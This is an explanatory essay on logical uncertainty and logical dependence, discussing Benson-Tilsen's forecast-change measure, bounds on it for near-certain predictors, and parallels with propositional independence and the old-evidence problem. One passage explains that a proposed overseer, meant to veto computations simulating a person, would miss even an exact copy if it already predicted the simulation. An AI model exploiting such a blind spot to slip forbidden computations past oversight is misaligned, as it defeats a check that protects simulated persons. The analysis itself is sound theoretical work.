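# Logical omniscience and logical dependence: why a predictor that knows too much cannot see what depends on what

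## What does it mean for one computation to be informative about another?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. A short program can generate the digits in order, so whether the googolth digit (position 10^100) is odd or even is already determined, but nobody knows which it is. The longest calculation on record reached only 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10^14, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). A sensible person would still assign a probability of one half to the digit being odd, and LessWrong's reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes making sense of this probability as the field's primary goal.

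Learning what one program printed can sometimes help someone make a much better guess at what another will print. Logical dependence is the relation between the two programs that makes this possible. One proposed way to detect it is to tell a good predictor the first program's output and measure how much its prediction for the second changes. This test works only while the predictor does not already know the second program's output.

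### Facts that thinking alone can settle

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output. A coin toss that the observer missed may have set the input, in which case no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the observer has not had time to do the same. In that case the observer can find the answer by thinking alone, so thinking for longer should change their beliefs without their observing anything new.

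In a technical report announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. They hold that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this sort. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, extend the example to a whole universe. An agent might know the true physics and the exact initial conditions, and so have no empirical uncertainty about which universe it lives in, but still be able to infer only very roughly what happens there.

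Standard probability theory rules out such an agent. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in classical logic every statement implies every true one. So a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The idealising assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience.

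Philosophers encountered the same problem in the logic of knowledge, where *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book with identifying it. In the usual models, an agent knows whatever holds in every possible world that it cannot rule out. If p holds in all of those worlds and p implies q, then q holds in all of them too, so the agent knows q without doing any reasoning. This closure under implication is the best-known form of the problem. In the same models, an agent who knows one statement also knows every logically equivalent statement, however different the two look. This matters a good deal for computations because two programs may be equivalent although nobody would guess it from their code.

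Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, observed that a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 essay, opens with that passage and replies that the problem is general, because whenever evidence e entails a hypothesis h, the theory requires at least as much confidence in h as in e. Pi is a mild case, since an algorithm exists and just costs too much to run. In other cases, nobody has an algorithm for finding out whether h follows from e, or somebody has one but the person making the decision has no access to it.

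Assigning a probability of 0.5 to each parity of the digit and otherwise reasoning as before does not help much. LessWrong's entry illustrates the problem with a bet on the googolth digit. Either "the digit is even" or "the digit is odd" is false, and a false statement of this kind implies every other statement, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bettor who gives the false statement a probability of 0.5 and then follows the rules of logic will value the bet at $500 million or more. Evidently a reasoner must be able to consider a wrong answer without drawing every possible conclusion from it, and it is not obvious how to write rules for that.

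### A predictor, a knowledge base and a changed forecast

In the everyday sense, one thing is informative about another when the two are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* gives the example of tree rings, whose number carries information about when the tree began to grow. Correlation requires variation, and trees vary in both age and number of rings. But a program that takes no input prints the same thing in every possible world, so the outputs of two such programs can't be correlated in this sense.

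In February 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later a co-author of *Logical Induction*, suggested an answer in which a limited reasoner's forecasts about the computations vary, rather than the computations themselves. He published it as *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* under his forum name, TsviBT (2016).

A predictor, P, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs of computations. A knowledge base, K, is a list of computation outputs available to P. P(Y|K) is P's forecast for computation Y when it has K, and it gives a probability for each possible output y₁, y₂ and so on. For convenience, Benson-Tilsen assumes that every computation is labelled with its running time and a finite description of its possible outputs. This rules out programs that never halt and gives P a definite set of outputs to assign probabilities to. P(Y|K) is only what the algorithm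 returns when run with K, so nothing so far guarantees that the numbers obey the probability axioms, even though the notation looks like conditional probability.

Suppose the outputs of two computations, X and Y, are not in K, and X in fact outputs x. We run P on Y twice, first with K and then with "X = x" added to K, which gives the forecasts P(Y|K) and P(Y|K ∪ {X = x}). The logical information that X carries about Y, relative to P and K, is how much the forecast changes between the two runs.

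The measure is meaningful only if P is "good", a word Benson-Tilsen deliberately leaves imprecise because its definition depends on what the measure is for. Roughly, if there is a reliable way to predict Y faster or more accurately by using the result of X, P should use it, across a wide variety of knowledge bases. No such predictor was available. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports on a year's work towards two properties that such a reasoner should have. One is a sense of frequency, so that without other information the reasoner assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that the googolth digit of pi is a 7. The other is a weakened version of the probability axioms, suited to reasoners who have not finished thinking. The researchers had achieved each property separately but found it difficult to achieve both at once.

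Benson-Tilsen lists several ways to score the change and does not choose among them. Let pᵢ be the probability of output yᵢ before P learns the output of X, and qᵢ its probability afterwards.

Entropy measures how spread out a forecast is, in bits: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 1 for an even split between two outputs and 0 for certainty. The score is the drop in entropy, H(p) − H(q), when a new fact changes the forecast from p to q. It can be negative, since a new fact may make an overconfident forecast less certain.

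The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), compares the two forecasts output by output. It is never negative, and it is infinite if P now assigns positive probability to an output that it had assigned zero.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The last score is q(y*) − p(y*), where y* is Y's actual output. It is the only one of the four that distinguishes a forecast that has improved from one that has merely changed, but calculating it requires knowing y*.

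The scores can disagree badly. The table gives the scores for two changes of forecast about a computation with two possible outputs, the first of which is correct.

| Score | From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) | From (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.28 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gain for the true output | 0.3 | −0.6 |

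If seeing X makes a predictor switch from one confident forecast about Y to an equally confident opposite one, its forecast has changed but the entropy stays the same. KL divergence and total variation therefore seem safer for detecting dependence. The change in the probability assigned to Y's true output is a better measure of whether X helps predict Y. All four measures are zero when X leaves the forecast unchanged, which is always the case for a predictor that can work out Y by itself.

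We can measure either the change that X's actual output produces or the change one could have expected beforehand. Suppose P is 99% sure that X will print 0, which would hardly affect its forecast for Y, and allows a 1% chance that X will print 1, which would settle Y. If X does print 1, the actual change is large even though the expected change was small. The expected change is the average score of the changes produced by adding each possible output xⱼ to K, weighted by P(X = xⱼ|K). Benson-Tilsen describes this as how much one could reasonably expect to learn about Y from X. For a coherent predictor, meaning one whose probabilities obey the probability axioms and which updates by conditioning, averaging either the entropy drop or the KL divergence gives Shannon's mutual information. Averaging the gain in probability for Y's true output gives zero, because a coherent predictor's expected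 future forecast equals its present one.

The expected change can be calculated without first running X. But X has only one real output, so every other xⱼ is a counterlogical, a supposition that a computation has an output it does not have. For each of these, P must forecast Y with a falsehood of arithmetic on its list of facts. Benson-Tilsen saw no reason to expect sensible behaviour in such cases. He was discussing a different use of the scheme, for values that depend on what some part of the world would have done, but the worry also applies here. Given a strange output for X, P might stop treating X as related to Y. Its forecast for Y would then reveal little about how the two are connected, but would still be included in the average.

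### The XOR example

A small example shows how logical information differs from ordinary information. Let X and Y be difficult, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1. Let Z be their exclusive or, X ⊕ Y, which is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. Z's code contains the code of both X and Y verbatim. P initially gives X and Y each a probability of 0.5 of being 1 and treats them as independent, so it also gives Z a probability of 0.5.

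Suppose that X and Y both output 1, which makes Z equal to 0, and add "Y = 1" to the knowledge base. P's forecast for X should stay at 0.5, since Y is unrelated to X and P has the same time as before to guess at X. The forecast for Z should improve. Previously P had to divide its time between two hard problems, and a good guess at one doesn't help predict Z without a good guess at the other. Now P can spend all its time on X. Benson-Tilsen supposes that its confidence in the right value, Z = 0, rises to about 0.8. That figure is illustrative rather than measured, but a good predictor's confidence should rise here. In the first column of the table above, this change scores about 0.28 bits by entropy or KL divergence and 0.3 by the other two measures.

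Shannon's mutual information between Y and Z, by contrast, is exactly zero. The four combinations of outputs for X and Y each have probability one quarter. Learning that Y is 1 leaves two equally likely cases, X = 0 with Z = 1 and X = 1 with Z = 0, so Z is still as likely to be 0 as 1. Once Y is known, X provides a whole bit about Z, so this measure attributes all the information to X only because X was learned second. Benson-Tilsen counts the disagreement as a point in favour of his own measure, since "Y really is informative about Z" for anyone who has to compute Z. That seems right, because someone who is given Y is already halfway to computing Z.

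Benson-Tilsen's example assumes, as he mentions in passing, that P gets roughly twice as long to predict a computation with twice as much code. P therefore gets twice as much time for a query about Z as for a query about X. When P is given the value of Y, it can spend all of the time for Z on X, which makes its prediction more confident. As a result, P assigns different probabilities to equivalent statements. Given that Y is 1, "X is 1" and "Z is 0" are equivalent, but P gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.8, which no coherent predictor could do. The effect in the example is thus a by-product of P's limits, and the same three computations would give different scores if P's time were allotted differently. Benson-Tilsen notes that the notation could include the time explicitly.

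The measure also need not be symmetric, unlike mutual information. Learning Y helps P predict Z, but learning that Z is 0 tells P only that X and Y agree, which is of little use if P has just enough time to make a poor guess at either. Showing that two computations are informative about each other therefore requires running the comparison in both directions.

### What the measure was for

Benson-Tilsen mainly wanted a way to find parts of two world-models that serve the same function. He started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every computable hypothesis about where its observations come from and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Each hypothesis is a black box that takes in observations and outputs predictions, so an agent that plans with these hypotheses has no way to attach value to anything represented inside them.

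Suppose one hypothesis models a room by its physics and another uses a wire-frame simulation of the same room. Both models contain a chair, though their descriptions of it may share no lines. Either model's answer should help P guess the other's, at least for questions such as what happens if the chair tips by sixty degrees. The method still finds this link when both models are fully specified and deterministic, so that the only uncertainty is P's, as long as P is not powerful enough to simulate each model directly.

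The same matching might help an agent through what Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis, in which the things it values do not appear in its new and better model of the world. For example, an agent that moves from classical to quantum mechanics finds that people are made of different stuff than it had thought. Benson-Tilsen thinks a happy person in one theory and a happy person in the other still perform very similar computations, so they ought to be logically informative about each other, and the agent could use this to transfer its values to the new theory. More speculatively, someone trying to understand a decision could look at corresponding parts across many hypotheses and ask which of them influenced it. Benson-Tilsen also considered using the measure to limit what an agent may compute about people, but judged that unworkable.

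This measure is appealing partly because a forecast does not depend on how a programmer has arranged the code. A search procedure can be spread over dozens of functions, each making a small change to the data, so that nothing in the program looks like a search. The measure still detects the connection if the procedure's result helps P predict the result of an ordinary search. A more exact measure faces a well-known obstacle, since Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from their code whether two programs have the same input-output behaviour. Benson-Tilsen reports Sam Eisenstat's suggestion that the theorem may be "mostly false" in some important senses, because one may be able to discern most of the behaviour of most programs. The measure fits this suggestion because it requires only a better guess, not a proof of equivalence.

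It is harder to say what a "part" of a program is. Benson-Tilsen proposed a small selection of bits from the complete record of the program's run, which someone looking at the record could pick out with little computation. He thought this definition fails, but offered it in case it gave somebody a better idea. He was also pretty sure that programs do not, in general, divide into pieces with separate jobs.

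He wrote of the scheme, at the top of the post, "I don't think this works as stated", and added that one should probably sidestep problems of this kind anyway. One of his reasons was that the scheme would at best find abstract structures that two models share. Somebody would still have to write down examples of the structures that people care about, which he took to be most of the problem. Another was that observation and calculation can't be cleanly separated. If the world contains a computer that is running something relevant to Y, looking at its screen is as informative as reasoning, and a proper theory would have to count both.

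A deeper difficulty is the choice of P. Different predictors may use the result of X differently, and so give different measures of how informative it is. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the choice of a reference computer in Solomonoff induction, which affects which hypotheses count as simple, and sees some hope that here too the choice would stop mattering in large enough cases. But predictors also differ in strength, and a stronger predictor is not a better detector because, as he puts it, the definition relies on ignorance to detect logical dependence. He does not think this is necessarily fatal, but it seems to call for a canonical account of prediction under logical uncertainty that would settle how strong P should be, and he does not have one. Without it, the measure can miss even an obvious dependence. If Y works by running a copy of X, and P is strong enough to have found the output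 of Y already, then X scores zero.

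## Why does a predictor that knows the answer find nothing informative?

The result is zero for every choice of score. Benson-Tilsen writes that a predictor that can work out Y will have "the same point distribution" whatever else it learns, meaning that all its forecasts give probability 1 to Y's actual output. He does not prove this or say how far the scores fall when P is nearly certain. The proofs, bounds and worked examples below are original applications of textbook probability and logic, except where they name an author.

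### When P is certain

Suppose that P is coherent and gives probability 1 to Y having the output y*. Let x be any output of X to which P gives a positive probability. After P learns that X = x, its forecast is

P(Y = y*|K ∪ {X = x}) = P(Y = y* and X = x|K) / P(X = x|K).

Y's other outputs have total probability 0, so they contribute nothing to the probability that X = x. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore equal, and the forecast is still 1. Entropy is 0 before and after. The KL divergence has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/1), which is 0. The other two scores are differences between identical numbers, so they are 0 too, and the expected scores are averages of these zeros.

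The proof assumes nothing about X except that P gives x a positive probability, so X could be a subroutine of Y, an exact copy of Y, or Y itself. Probability theory calls two variables independent when learning one leaves the forecast for the other unchanged. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives an equivalent test: the probability of each pair of values equals the product of their separate probabilities. A computation whose output P already knows passes this test even when paired with itself, since 1 = 1 × 1. But if anything depends on Y, an exact copy of Y does. The zero is therefore a fact about P and gives no information about how Y works.

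Now suppose that P is certain that X = x but uncertain about Y. Then P(Y = y|K ∪ {X = x}) is P(Y = y and X = x|K) divided by 1, which equals P(Y = y|K). The forecast stays the same because P was already using X's value. For example, if Y is the exclusive or of X and some difficult computation, Y still depends on X, but conditioning on X's value adds nothing to what P already had. The definition of logical information requires that X's output not be in K, but this does little to prevent the problem, because P can be certain of an output that isn't in K. We also can't condition P on a different output, x′, because the denominator would be P(X = x′|K), which is 0, so the forecast would be undefined.

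In *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory*, Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) find the idea that a sentence conveys no information to someone who can already deduce it in early work by Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and in a little-known paper by Claude Shannon. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, a sentence with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. For example, if the four combinations of truth and falsity for propositions A and B are equally likely, "not A, or B" is true in three of them, so it has probability 3/4 and carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. A sentence that is true in all four has probability 1 and carries no information. In the same way, "X outputs x" carries no information for a predictor that gives it probability 1.

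This is the normal case for a fully coherent predictor. Logical omniscience makes it certain of the output of every program that halts, so every pair of computations scores zero. *Extension of Boolean algebra by a Bayesian operator* (2011) gives a related result for a logic with its own independence relation. If A implies B and B is independent of A, then either A is a contradiction or B is a tautology. These are marginal cases in most subjects, but relative to the rules of arithmetic, every statement about a halting program's output behaves as a contradiction or a tautology.

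### When P is nearly certain

The measure might work again if P is still slightly uncertain. To check, suppose that P assigns coherent probabilities to the combined outputs of X and Y but has not worked out everything that arithmetic implies. Let Y have two possible outputs, and let e be the probability that P gives to the less likely one.

The expected drop in entropy is P's current entropy minus its average entropy after learning X. Entropy is never negative, so the drop can't exceed the current entropy, h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For a coherent predictor, the expected KL divergence equals the expected drop in entropy, so it has the same limit.

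For total variation, the score is how far the probability of Y's less likely output moves from e. P's possible forecasts after learning X must average e, and their average distance from e is greatest when every output of X makes P certain of Y's output. The probability then rises to 1 with probability e and falls to 0 with probability 1 − e, so the average distance is e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

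We can also measure how much X would help predict Y's true output. The log score rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. If P favors the true output, it already gives that output probability 1 − e. Learning X can raise this to at most 1, a gain of at most log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits.

| P's doubt, e | Most expected information (bits) | Most expected total variation | Most log-score gain if P leans the right way (bits) |
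|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.18 | 0.152 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.0198 | 0.0145 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |

An exact copy of Y reaches all of these limits, and nothing can score higher. When P assigns 99.9% probability to one value of Y, a copy of Y provides about 0.011 bits. If P instead started at 50%, a computation that could only move its forecast to 56% or 44% would score about the same. A score of 0.011 bits might therefore come from a weak connection or an exact copy, and we can't tell which without knowing e.

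The last column applies only when P is right. If P is 99% confident in the wrong output, a copy of Y raises the probability of the truth from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 6.64 bits. If P is well calibrated, one in a hundred of its 99% confident forecasts is wrong, and the average gain from a copy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.081 bits, which equals h(0.01). More than four fifths of that gain comes from the wrong forecasts.

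The same pattern appears when X is strong evidence but not a copy. Suppose P assigns these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| X = 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

P is 99% sure that Y is 0 and equally sure that X is 0. If X turns out to be 0, the probability that Y is 1 falls from 1% to 0.1%, a total variation of only 0.009. If X turns out to be 1, that probability rises to 90%, which gives a total variation of 0.89 and a KL divergence of about 5.5 bits. The expected total variation is only 0.018 and the expected KL divergence only 0.065 bits, because P gives X just a 1% chance of being 1.

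Such surprises must be rare. Since P's possible forecasts average e, the chance that learning X will raise the probability of Y's less likely output to a or more is at most e/a. If e = 0.01, P gives at most a 2% chance that this probability will reach 0.5 or more. But X has only one real output, and if P has confidently predicted it correctly, learning it will barely change the forecast for Y. The actual change in the forecast therefore shows a strong dependence mainly when P has made a mistake, which happens less often the better P is.

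Treating a low score as evidence that two computations are unrelated could do real harm. Benson-Tilsen discusses an overseer that would veto any computation it found informative about a simulation of a particular person. The veto is meant to stop an agent from running conscious and possibly suffering copies of that person. He objects, among other things, that the overseer might run the harmful computation itself while checking. Another objection follows from the bounds, because an overseer that could already predict the simulation would find nothing informative about it, and so would veto nothing, not even an exact copy.

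### Can rescaling the measure help?

The scores shrink with P's uncertainty, so an obvious repair is to divide the expected information by that uncertainty, h(e). This gives the share of P's remaining uncertainty about Y that X would remove. An exact copy of Y now scores 1 for every e above zero, as it should, but at e = 0 the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

The value that the fraction approaches as e shrinks can't fill this gap, because it depends on which of its doubts P loses first. Let Y be the exclusive or of X and W, two unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1. Y's code treats X and W the same way. Suppose P assigns a 1% probability to X outputting 1 and a 0.01% probability to W outputting 1. Then X accounts for 98% of P's uncertainty about Y, and W for 0.8%. If P had instead checked X more carefully than W, so that the two probabilities were swapped, these shares would be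 swapped too. If the two probabilities stay equal as they shrink toward zero, both shares approach one half.

Computations that Y never uses can also get some of the credit. Suppose P has calculated Y with its own multiplication routine and is uncertain of the result only because a bug in the routine might have produced the wrong answer. A program that tests for the bug then removes all of P's uncertainty about Y and scores 1, as a copy of Y would. It gets the same score for anything else that P has calculated with the routine and is uncertain about only for that reason. So when P is almost certain of Y, the fraction measures how a computation correlates with P's remaining uncertainty, whether that uncertainty is about a part of Y or only about a part of P.

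The Bayes factor looks more promising, because it doesn't include P's confidence in Y at all. It compares how strongly P would have expected X's output under each of Y's possible outputs:

B = P(X = x|Y = 1, K) / P(X = x|Y = 0, K).

When a coherent predictor learns that X = x, it multiplies its odds on Y = 1 by a Bayes factor B. Suppose X outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if Y is 1, and with probability 0.1 if Y is 0. Learning that X is 1 then multiplies the odds by 9. A predictor that started at 50% moves to 90%, one that started at 99% moves to about 99.9%, and one that started at 99.9% moves to about 99.99%. The forecast moves less each time, but the Bayes factor is 9 in all three cases.

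The Bayes factor stays at 9, however, only if gaining confidence in Y leaves the two conditional forecasts for X unchanged, which is not guaranteed. In the exclusive-or example, where P doubts X much more than W, learning that X is 0 favours Y = 0 by a factor of about 102, while learning that W is 0 favours it by a factor of only about 1.01. This is because, if Y were 1, P would assign nearly all the probability to X being 1 rather than W. The Bayes factor therefore has the same fault as the normalised measure.

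If P gives Y = 0 a probability of 0, the Bayes factor is undefined because its denominator is 0/0. To give the denominator a value, P would need to forecast X under the counterlogical that Y outputs 0. Classical logic can't guide that forecast, because the counterlogical implies every possible output of X. P could record the factor before becoming certain, but the factor would then describe an earlier version of P that knew less, and someone would have to choose how early a version to use.

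### How do the other contents of K affect the score?

The contents of K can hide or create a dependence between X and Y, even when P remains uncertain about both.

Suppose X outputs a digit from 0 to 9, and W and N are unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1. P gives each digit a probability of one tenth and each value of W and N a probability of one half. The program M outputs 1 if either X's digit is even or W is 1, but not both. Y outputs 1 if both M and N output 1. In fact X is 4, W is 0 and M is 1. The table shows how P's forecasts change as K grows.

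| Contents of K | P(Y = 1) before learning X | P(Y = 1) after learning X = 4 | Expected information from X (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| W = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| W = 0, M = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without W, P can't use the digit to predict M or, therefore, Y. Storing W creates the dependence, because P can now work out M from the digit. Storing M as well hides the dependence again, because Y uses the digit only through M. P still can't work out whether X is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and its forecast for Y is an even split, so the final dependence of zero doesn't come from P being certain of either computation.

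*Probabilistic Circuits* makes the general point that independence can appear or disappear in the context of other variables. For logical information it follows that the score neither steadily rises nor steadily falls as K grows. We can't correct for a large K by assuming that it makes the scores too low, or too high. Only the end point is predictable. Once K settles Y, a coherent predictor gives X a score of zero, and adding more true outputs will never raise it. (A predictor with a time limit has the further problem of needing time to read K.)

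The zero in the last row correctly shows that X would no longer help P to predict Y. But Y is still calculated from X, and someone using the measure to find out how Y works would miss this.

Somebody has to choose K, and the definition contains no rule for doing so. Calling X and Y dependent if X is informative about Y for at least one K would avoid the choice, but this is far too broad. If two unrelated computations each output 0 or 1, K could contain the output of a third program that runs both and reports whether they match. Learning either output would then settle the other, so any such pair would count as dependent. Requiring X to be informative for every K is too strict, because some K always determines Y, for instance by including the output of a program that runs Y and reverses its answer.

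### The same problem in propositional logic

The standard definition of logical independence makes this reliance on background knowledge explicit. *A Logical Notion of Conditional Independence* (Darwiche, 1997) gives the definition for propositional logic, which deals with formulas built from true-or-false variables. Independence is always relative to a database, a set of formulas that serve as background knowledge. Roughly, two sets of variables are independent given a third if, once we have full information about the third, nothing we learn about one set helps us infer anything about the other.

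*An Algebraic Notion of Conditional Independence, and Its Application to Knowledge Representation* (Heyninck, 2024) defines conditional independence precisely. Let Δ be the database and let A, B and C be separate sets of variables. Take any formula α about A, any formula β about B, and any complete assignment γ of truth values to C such that β and γ together are consistent with Δ. A and B are independent given C if, in every such case, Δ and γ imply α exactly when Δ, γ and β imply α. The definition has the same form as the comparison of two forecasts, with implication in place of probability.

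Lynn, Delgrande and Peppas give an everyday example in *Using Conditional Independence for Belief Revision*. An agent learns that refrigerators need power, that wind turbines generate the local power and that wind turbines kill birds. Its knowledge of refrigerators and its knowledge of birds are now connected, but only through the turbines. In a more formal example, Δ contains "p implies q" and "q implies r". Learning p allows us to infer r, so the two are dependent, but they are independent given the truth value of q. If q is true, r follows whether or not p is true. If q is false, p must also be false, and we learn nothing about r from that. Here q has the same role as the stored value of M above.

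A database can create dependence too. Suppose Δ contains only the statement that z is true if and only if exactly one of x and w is true. Learning x doesn't settle z, so x and z are independent. If we add w to Δ, learning x lets us infer that z is false.

If the database Δ is consistent and settles every variable, exactly one assignment of truth values makes all its formulas true. Any β that is consistent with Δ must be true under this assignment, so Δ already implies β. Adding β therefore changes nothing, and every set of variables is independent of every other. For A and B to be independent, it is enough that Δ settles all the variables in A or all those in B, which correspond to P being certain of Y or of X.

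The definition that Lynn and colleagues use gives the same result. They adapt it from earlier work, including *Conditional independence in propositional logic* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis, 2002). It says that A and B are independent given C if, whenever Δ and γ imply "α or β", they also imply α or imply β. When only one assignment is possible, Δ and γ imply every statement that is true in it. If "α or β" is true in that assignment, at least one of the two is true and therefore implied, so the condition always holds. If γ contradicts Δ, the two together imply everything, so the condition holds again. Kern-Isberner, Heyninck and Beierle set such contradictory cases aside as trivial when they work through an example in *Conditional Independence for Iterated Belief Revision*.

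Darwiche's definition tests only information that is consistent with the database, just as a coherent predictor can condition only on outputs with positive probability. If the database Δ is complete, this restriction makes every set of variables independent of every other. Without it, every set would depend on every other, because any β inconsistent with Δ would, together with Δ, imply every formula about A, including false ones that Δ alone does not imply. In either case, the definition cannot distinguish pairs that depend on each other from pairs that don't.

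Lang and Marquis's *Two forms of dependence in propositional logic* studies definability, in which a set of variables defines a variable y if every assignment of truth values to the set lets us determine the truth value of y. Relative to a complete database we can always determine y, so every set of variables defines it, even the empty set. Under definability, y therefore counts as depending on everything, for the same reason that it counts as depending on nothing under Darwiche's notion.

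In ordinary applications this hardly matters, because nobody has a complete database about birds and refrigerators. But a database that includes the rules of arithmetic and of the programming language settles every output of every program that halts. One response is to require that the database leave something open. *Argument Calculus and Networks* (2013) uses databases that link ordinary statements to a separate set of assumptions, as in "if a₁, it is raining" and "if a₃, then rain makes the grass wet". Such a database must not imply anything about the assumptions beyond what is logically valid, so it can never settle them. We could apply this to programs by letting the assumptions stand for calculations that nobody has done yet, but then the database would have to omit the rules that determine their results.

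Kern-Isberner and colleagues define independence in a way that allows one output to depend on another even when an agent is certain of both. Their definition uses an ordering of all possible worlds by plausibility, including the worlds the agent has rejected. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions can produce such an ordering. They give rank 0 to the most plausible worlds and higher ranks to worlds the agent disbelieves more strongly. Suppose an agent believes that X and Y both output 1, so it gives that case rank 0. It gives rank 1 to the case where both output 0, and rank 2 to the two cases where they differ. Its beliefs settle both outputs, so relative to those beliefs X and Y are independent. But if it then learns that X outputs 0, the most plausible remaining case is the one where Y also outputs 0, so it changes its mind about Y.

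The dependence survives here because the agent has ranked the cases it rejects. If X and Y are programs, the rejected cases are impossible, and the ranking has to specify which falsehoods of arithmetic go together. Such a ranking would supply the missing half of the Bayes factor, but somebody would have to provide it. Kern-Isberner and colleagues suggest that a knowledge engineer can look for independencies in background knowledge about the subject, and Lynn and colleagues assume that the engineer has already provided them. For two programs, the engineer would have to know beforehand which computations depend on which, and the measure was supposed to be used to find that out.

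## How have philosophers dealt with evidence already known and deductions that seem to say nothing new?

Philosophers of science ran into the same problem when they asked how facts support theories. Bayesians treat a person's degrees of belief as probabilities, and they usually say that a fact e confirms a hypothesis h for that person if P(h|e) is greater than P(h). In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour objected that, by this definition, a fact the person already knows cannot confirm any hypothesis for them.

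### Evidence that scientists already had

Glymour's best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference. He had not used the figure to build the theory. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) reports that he wrote of having heart palpitations when he found that the figure followed from the theory. Howson adds that practically all physicists, then and now, regard the Mercury result as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

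Let h be general relativity and e Mercury's anomalous motion. Einstein was already certain of e, so P(e) = 1 and P(e|h) = 1, and Bayes's theorem gives

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e) = P(h) × 1 / 1 = P(h).

Supposing that Einstein slightly doubted e hardly helps, because P(e|h) is at most 1, so P(h|e) is at most P(h)/P(e). If he gave e a probability of 0.99 and h a probability of 0.4, becoming certain of e could raise h to no more than about 0.404. Similarly, if a predictor is already certain of X's output, conditioning on that output cannot change its other probabilities.

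Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes two problems of old evidence. The historical problem is to explain how Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose when he thought about a fact he already knew. The ahistorical problem concerns a lasting relation between evidence and theory. Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for general relativity, although it no longer raises the confidence of anyone who learned about both long ago. If evidence is whatever raises confidence, it is hard to see what "good evidence" means in this case. Logical dependence looks more like the ahistorical problem, because whether Y depends on X should not be affected by which of them a predictor has worked out.

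### Learning that the theory entails the fact

Garber's answer to the historical problem is that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that h entails e. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make this discovery, because it knows everything a theory entails as soon as it considers the theory. Garber therefore attributes the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience, and looks for a way to drop it while keeping the probability axioms.

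I. J. Good had suggested representing the discovery that h entails e by setting P(e|h) to 1 and then adjusting other probabilities until they are coherent again. Garber points out that this does not help with old evidence, because if P(e) is already 1, so is P(e|h), and there is nothing to adjust.

Garber instead gives the sentence "h entails e" a probability of its own. He treats it as a unit with no internal structure, like "it is raining", so the axioms alone allow it any probability from 0 to 1. To make it behave like an entailment, he adds one rule, that anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" must be certain of e. He then proves that a reasoner can obey the rule and the axioms and still be unsure of every such sentence, apart from a few trivial ones. In his numerical example, P(e) is 1 and the remaining probabilities are as follows.

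| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before the discovery, h has a probability of 0.4. Learning that the entailment holds rules out the right-hand column, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

If the table instead has 0.1 in the top left cell and 0.3 in each of the other three, h and the entailment both still start at 0.4, but learning of the entailment lowers h to 0.25. As Garber notes, the probability of h rises only if the person considers the entailment more likely when h is true than when h is false, and he found no illuminating way to say when that is reasonable to expect. So he shows that a Bayesian can gain confidence from an old fact, but leaves open whether Einstein should have. According to Howson, a later refinement by John Earman secures the increase.

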